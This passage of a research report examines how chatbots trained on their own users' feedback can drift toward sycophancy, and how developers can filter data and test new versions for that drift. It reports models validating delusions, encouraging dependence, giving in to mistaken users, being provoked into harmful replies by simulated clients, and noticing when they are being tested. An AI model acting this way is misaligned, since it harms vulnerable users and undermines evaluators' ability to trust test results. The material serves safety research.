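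Scoring training replies against the current model's replies could be a weakness in a feedback loop. If an earlier version of the same chatbot wrote most of the training replies, the current model would write similar ones, and many scores would be close to zero. The filter could catch replies that were worse than the model's usual ones but miss problems common to both. Comparing the data with the original model's replies would make gradual drift easier to see.

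A faster version of the score leaves out the model's own reply and uses only v · a(x, y). It avoids this weakness but also flags replies that would hardly change the model. Kowal and colleagues compared both scores with their slower method, Concept Influence, which estimates how giving an example more weight in training would change the model's activity along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the faster version, 142 seconds with the persona-vector formula and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence.

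The researchers tested these methods on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or incorrect solutions to maths problems. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less malicious, and similar tests for sycophancy gave largely consistent results. Concept Influence worked best overall. The method that needed the least computation sometimes failed on the maths examples, where the errors did not resemble the malicious behaviour they caused.

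They also tested the filtering on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of its English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of examples rated safest by the method that needed the least compute, the model scored 67 for instructions and 0.8 for malice. They did not repeat this test for sycophancy.

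Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) extends the idea to training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers studied an open model that had begun to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They measured how the model's activity had changed during preference training, then looked for pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differed in the same direction.

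Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Using a model as a judge worked less well at that scale and cost about $500, compared with about $30 for the new method once the researchers had built it. The judge did better when they removed only a few pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels of the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them, reduced the behaviour by 78% but made the model slightly worse at maths.

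### When there is no bad example to remove

The same method failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small OLMo 3 model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, but the researchers found no example in the roughly 260,000 training pairs of a model giving in to a mistaken user. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy.

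The problem came from which models had written the replies. In almost half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred reply and a tiny one the rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to make the model as sycophantic as the full dataset did.

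Blank and colleagues therefore recommend taking the preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. Goodfire's results also support checking which models wrote the replies. Twenty models wrote its dataset, and dropping every pair that involved the four worst cut the harmful behaviour by 84%, more than removing individual pairs did.

In a feedback loop, a developer might pair the current chatbot's replies with a weaker model's and mark the chatbot's as preferred. The next model trained on those pairs could become more sycophantic even if every conversation was about spreadsheets, much as a preference for owls passed between models through lists of numbers. Blank and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, so this effect is possible but not established for emotional conversations.

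Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested a habit closer to Martin's case, telling people their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples, used several methods to find the examples most responsible for the habit, removed the top 10% and trained again. The model validated feelings about as often as when they removed examples at random, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid". Training only on coding problems also produced the habit, though less strongly.

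Their methods did work on a dataset in which half the examples gave risky financial advice. A model acting as judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Filtering may therefore work well against a concentrated source of bad advice but poorly against a general manner of speaking.

Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly draws out an assistant character the model learned earlier. This explanation fits the habit of validating feelings less well than it fits the other habits, because fine-tuning did seem to teach some of it. Validating feelings is often harmless, but Blank and colleagues' result suggests that giving in to mistaken users, a more harmful habit, can be just as hard to filter out.

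Developers might do better to learn what a dataset teaches before they train on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with tools that examine a model's internal activity.

### Ignoring ratings and capping heavy users

A developer could keep Martin's conversation but leave his thumbs-up out of the reward, so his approval would no longer raise the score of similar replies. However, the reward model could still learn to favour agreement from the ratings of people complaining about their boss, and supervised fine-tuning could still copy the reply Martin received. If the developer excluded distressed users' ratings, it would also lose the thumbs-down from conversations in which a chatbot had frightened someone. It could send those conversations to human reviewers without using the ratings as a reward.

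Capping the number of conversations each user contributes helps when a few people supply much of the data. Suppose 990 users contribute two conversations each and ten users contribute 200 each. The ten supply about half of the conversations, but a limit of ten per person would reduce their share to about 5%.

In real chat data, some internet addresses can contribute far more conversations than others. Story writing was the most common task in WildChat, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues counted only one conversation per address, requests for explanations overtook it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses from a later version of the dataset, and with them 677,000 conversations, or about 218 per address. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4. An address isn't always one person, and some of the heaviest use may have come from automated scripts.

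Companies with user accounts could apply a cap more accurately, as long as they did so before separating chats from user IDs. They would also need to limit words, since one conversation can run to hundreds of messages. But a cap only limits how much each person contributes, so the model can still learn from overly agreeable replies if thousands of people each approve a few.

### Keeping the message and replacing the reply

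Zheng and colleagues point out that users' messages are valuable even when the replies are poor, because another model can answer them again. They trained one model on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by user votes, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The second scored 6.03 out of 10 on a test of general conversation and the first scored 5.86, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of the open models' answers. The comparison isn't exact because the second dataset also contained more text, but it suggests that which model wrote the replies can matter more than whether users approved of them.

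OpenAI's work with clinicians is the best-documented example of replacing replies to distressed users. Clinicians wrote and rated replies, and OpenAI drew up detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas. The company deployed the resulting update on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In one published example of the new behaviour, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

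| Area | Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real use | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The automated scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't show how often the chatbot failed in ordinary use. OpenAI used its guides to define success in both the training and the automated test, so a high score partly measures how well the model learned the guides. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, although they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes the improvement on suicide and self-harm to both the model and additional safeguards.

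The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the ratings depended considerably on individual judgment. A model trained on one clinician's replies would learn some of that clinician's preferences, and a developer could reduce this effect by using replies from several clinicians.

Clinicians' time also limits rewriting. If each reply takes 15 minutes, rewriting one reply in each of the 3,000 severe conversations from the earlier example would take 750 hours, and doing so for all 20,790 flagged conversations would take about 5,200 hours. But false alarms do less damage when a developer rewrites flagged conversations than when it deletes them, because rewriting still produces a good reply to someone who was merely sad.

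### Training on therapy sessions

Mental-health companies could also take replies from conversations between therapists and patients. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Are Training on Real Therapy Sessions* (2026) reports that Lyra Health trains models on curated therapy transcripts, but cites no evidence. ClearHealthCosts (2026) notes that Ash, an AI mental-health company, advertises its product as "Built on real, expert data". That data could include therapy sessions, or it could be examples that experts wrote for training.

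Therapists may also supply session records for AI training without intending to. Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025) reports that some companies selling AI note-taking software to therapists have terms that let them sell patients' records and use them to train other AI products. But one note-taking company says it does not train on what patients and therapists discuss, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that contracts between health systems and AI companies vary similarly.

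Transcripts of therapy sessions would add data from outside the feedback loop, since no chatbot wrote either side. They would also show how a professional disagrees with someone in distress. Such disagreement may be rare in chatbot transcripts. But a therapist may challenge a patient after months of building trust, and the same words could hurt someone who has just opened an app.

Consent is a more serious problem, because patients who agree to let software take notes have not necessarily agreed to have their data used to train a chatbot. Removing names may not protect their privacy, because people who know them can recognize them from the story of a divorce or a breakdown. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst quoted by The Markup, warns that records of mental illness can affect people's jobs, custody of their children and immigration cases.

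### Practice in crises against privacy

If developers removed all conversations with distressed users from the training data, the people most at risk would depend on what the model had learned from other data. The earlier version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in only 27% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. Its general ability didn't make up for a lack of specific training, although OpenAI has not said how many such conversations it was trained on.

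Keeping all the data is hard to justify too. Opt-out terms assume that people can weigh a choice about their data, which someone in a manic episode may be unable to do. A company could ask again some weeks later, before using the conversation. Fewer people would agree, and those who had recovered would probably be more likely to answer, but consent given then would mean more.

Clinicians can write both sides of invented conversations for training, so developers don't have to use the conversations of everyone in crisis. Developers can check whether the invented messages are realistic by comparing them with a small number of real ones, used with consent, since real users hint, joke and change the subject in ways that an expert might not think to write. Developers could exclude other severe conversations both from the examples a model learns to imitate and from training on ratings, though the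 classifier used to identify them will miss some.

Developers can also use conversations to train a detector instead of the chatbot. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of general training. A better detector could send more people in crisis to a careful reply without teaching the chatbot to imitate its past replies, but it would still depend on private conversations.

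## Testing whether a new model version has drifted

Whatever a developer does to the training data, it still has to check the next model for drift. It can compare how often the old and new versions validate harmful beliefs, discourage outside help and invite reliance. Each rate should count only conversations in which the behaviour could have occurred. If the developer measures harmful validation as a share of all conversations, the rate will rise when a larger share of them involve delusional users, even if the model replies exactly as before. The developer should also count replies that withhold comfort a user needed, since a model can reduce harmful validation by being cold to everyone.

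The developer needs separate results for distressed users. Suppose they are 2% of users, and the rate of harmful validation rises from 5% to 50% for them but stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises by only 0.02 × 45, or 0.9 percentage points. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, one per user, the number of harmful cases would rise from about 50 to 59. The chance that two such samples from an unchanged model would differ by at least 9 cases is more than one in three. In a sample of 500 conversations with distressed users, the number would rise from about 25 to 250, an obvious increase.

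A simple subtraction separates this kind of drift from a general change:

extra drift = change in rate for distressed users − change in rate for everyone else.

Here it is 45 points. If both rates had risen by 10 points, it would be zero, and the developer would know that the model had become more agreeable with everyone.

### Fixed prompts

The simplest test is to give both versions the same messages and score the replies the same way. OpenAI did this with the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The October version scored much higher, and a change in users can't explain the difference because the messages were identical.

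A fixed prompt can be a long transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, describes the company's offline tests as typically very long conversations that include undesired replies from past models. These test whether a new model continues its predecessors' mistakes, which short prompts can't do. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that models criticised delusional claims presented alone but affirmed the same claims in conversation. Telling a model to be honest produced some disagreement, but the model usually went back to affirming the claims within a few turns. The experiments were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

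Fixed prompts are limited because the user can't react to the model's replies. If a new version more subtly encourages Martin to rely on it, the test won't show whether he would.

### Simulated users

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built their test from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and wrote messages for each that moved from early warning signs to a crisis. They ran four models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, through every scenario, for a total of 157,054 turns.

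GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely, excluding opening turns that only set the scene. It rated 53% as improving the situation, 10% as neutral and 37% as making it worse. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made the situation worse more than 70% of the time. The models tended to do worse with elderly users.

The researchers modelled the scenarios on known failures, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm people. The judge received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that built up over several replies. A researcher with a background in psychology checked a random subset of the scenarios for plausibility, but that check did not cover the judge's verdicts.

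Other simulations try to provoke the worst reply a model will give. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues had a simulated client revise its approach up to five times until the model responded harmfully. This worked in 91% to 99.7% of attempts, depending on the model, and encouraging dependence was among the easiest failures to produce. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but poor at detecting drift, because a failure rate already near 99% has little room to rise.

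### Clinicians' ratings

An automated judge is useful only if clinicians would broadly agree with it. To check this, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate single exchanges from their simulated conversations, and collected 488 ratings. The judge's scores for concerning behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41.

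The judge was therefore about as good as one more clinician, but one clinician is not a very reliable guide. The researchers put the reliability of a single clinician's rating at 0.31. By a standard formula, averaging the ratings of n clinicians gives a reliability of

0.31n / (1 + 0.31(n − 1)),

or about 0.69 for five clinicians. A developer who wants to detect a modest drift would need several clinicians to rate each exchange, and they shouldn't know which version wrote it.

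The audit measured severity on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), not the percentage of conversations that failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Simulated users who sought emotional dependence on the chatbot drew more concerning replies than those who sought reassurance.

The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning. A drift test needs a comparison group like this to measure how much more the new version has drifted with distressed users than with healthy ones.

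### Real conversations

Developers can also measure real use without having staff read everyone's messages. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, a model classified the conversations and researchers saw mainly the totals. OpenAI also used production traffic to estimate how much its October 2025 update had improved replies to distressed users. Such measurements can reveal changes in users as well as in the model, but can't easily separate the two. If harmful validation rises after a release, the new model may be more agreeable, or more people may be bringing it delusional beliefs.

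A compromise is to give the new model real messages that people sent to the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes estimates of this kind, based on the range of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking. One estimate was that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with the policy on harassment, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. The same approach would work for harmful validation. But people wrote those messages in response to the old model, so the estimate leaves out any effect the new model has on what they say next.

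### Whether recent versions have improved

Newer models generally do better with distressed users. In the broadest independent comparison, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people more often.

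Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models have all improved, although a rate of 36% is still high. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a crisis as a practical task, such as helping to write farewell notes. Transluce could test the older models only through developer interfaces, so the original consumer apps may have behaved differently.

OpenAI's own tests also show improvement. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test of difficult conversations. With protections for under-18s switched on, it also did better on emotional reliance and self-harm in that age group.

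OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most tests have focused on emergencies. It developed this public benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations, including those about everyday stress and difficult relationships. A widower who feels abandoned by his friends is more likely to have a conversation like these than one about a suicidal crisis.

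Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose harmful validation rises by one point per update, from 5% to 10% over five updates. With 1,000 test conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between neighbouring versions is about 2 points, so each new version would look about as safe as the last. Comparing the fifth update with the original would reveal the problem. Such a decline could build up quickly, since OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October and GPT-6.2 in November.

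To compare a new version with the original model, a developer has to keep the original and run it again on the current test rather than rely on its old scores. OpenAI warns that results from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. Outside researchers will lose one obvious reference model when access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API ends in January 2027.

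### Finding out whether the loop caused a change

A model can improve despite a harmful feedback loop if safety training has a stronger effect, and it can get worse for reasons unrelated to distressed users. To measure the loop's effect, a developer would have to train matched models that differ only in what they learn from these users.

All the models would start from the same weights in every round and follow the same training recipe. Where the developer removed conversations with distressed users, it would replace them with an equal amount of ordinary ones. The table gives invented rates of harmful validation, measured on the same test each time.

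| What the model learns from distressed users | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 11% |
| Conversations, without ratings | 11% | 13% |
| Conversations and ratings, always from users of the original model | 14% | 15% |
| Conversations and ratings, from users of its own latest version | 14% | 24% |

The last two models are equally agreeable after the first round because, until then, everyone has been talking to the original model. By round 5 they differ by 9 points, which is the effect of feedback, since only the last model has been learning from conversations that its own earlier versions influenced. The 4-point gap between the first and third models is the effect of training on distressed users' data without feedback. The ratings also matter, because without them a model that learns from its own users reaches only 13%.

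Each model in the loop needs its own randomly assigned users, or the models would influence one another's data. A separate group has to use the original model, unchanged, throughout the test. If that group's messages change, something other than the retraining must be the cause, perhaps the news or other chatbots that people use.

Another group of users would talk to each new version without contributing training data. Their conversations would show whether the drift extends to people the model has never learned from. Comparing their messages with those of the original model's users would show whether the newer versions had changed what people write.

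These groups would have to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a group of 100,000 would include only about 70 such people a week. The developer should also train each model several times with different random seeds. In the earlier experiment on repeated fine-tuning, sycophancy increased in only five of ten repeats.

The main obstacle is ethical, because a company shouldn't give distressed users a model that it expects to harm them. It could still run the first round by training matched models on data it already has and testing them offline. This would measure the effects of imitation and ratings, but not of feedback. For later rounds, it could use simulated users, or deploy only versions that pass its safety tests, though this would probably make the loop look weaker than it is. No company appears to have published results from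 even the first round.

### Why test results can mislead

Clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit rated 44% of the simulated exchanges as reading like genuine ones, 36% as broadly plausible and only 1% as clearly artificial. But a simulated user can write realistic messages and still behave unlike a real user over time. A real user might fall asleep, phone a sister or come back three months later in a worse state. Dependence is particularly hard to simulate in ten turns.

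A judge model may also share the biases it is supposed to detect. In the same audit, Anthropic's models played the users and scored the replies, and an Anthropic model came out safest. When the researchers gave both jobs to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9, still better than any other model's score in the original audit. For a drift test, the developer should use the same judge for both versions and check it against clinicians. If the developer retrained the judge on the same ratings as the chatbot, the chatbot might validate users excessively and the judge might stop marking it down, so the scores would not show the change.

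Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot noticed that it was being audited, but newer models may be better at noticing. When OpenAI reran about 50,000 internal coding tasks, it found signs of such awareness in the models' written reasoning in 2.6% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.8% with GPT-6 Sol and 8.8% with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

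Leaving out every task in which any of the three models showed these signs barely changed one main result. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring about coding, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over that reasoning than its predecessor. To check for the same problem in emotional conversations, a developer could compare a model's replies to simulated users with its replies to similar messages from real users who had consented. If the model were more careful with the simulated users, its test scores would overstate how safe it is for someone like Martin.
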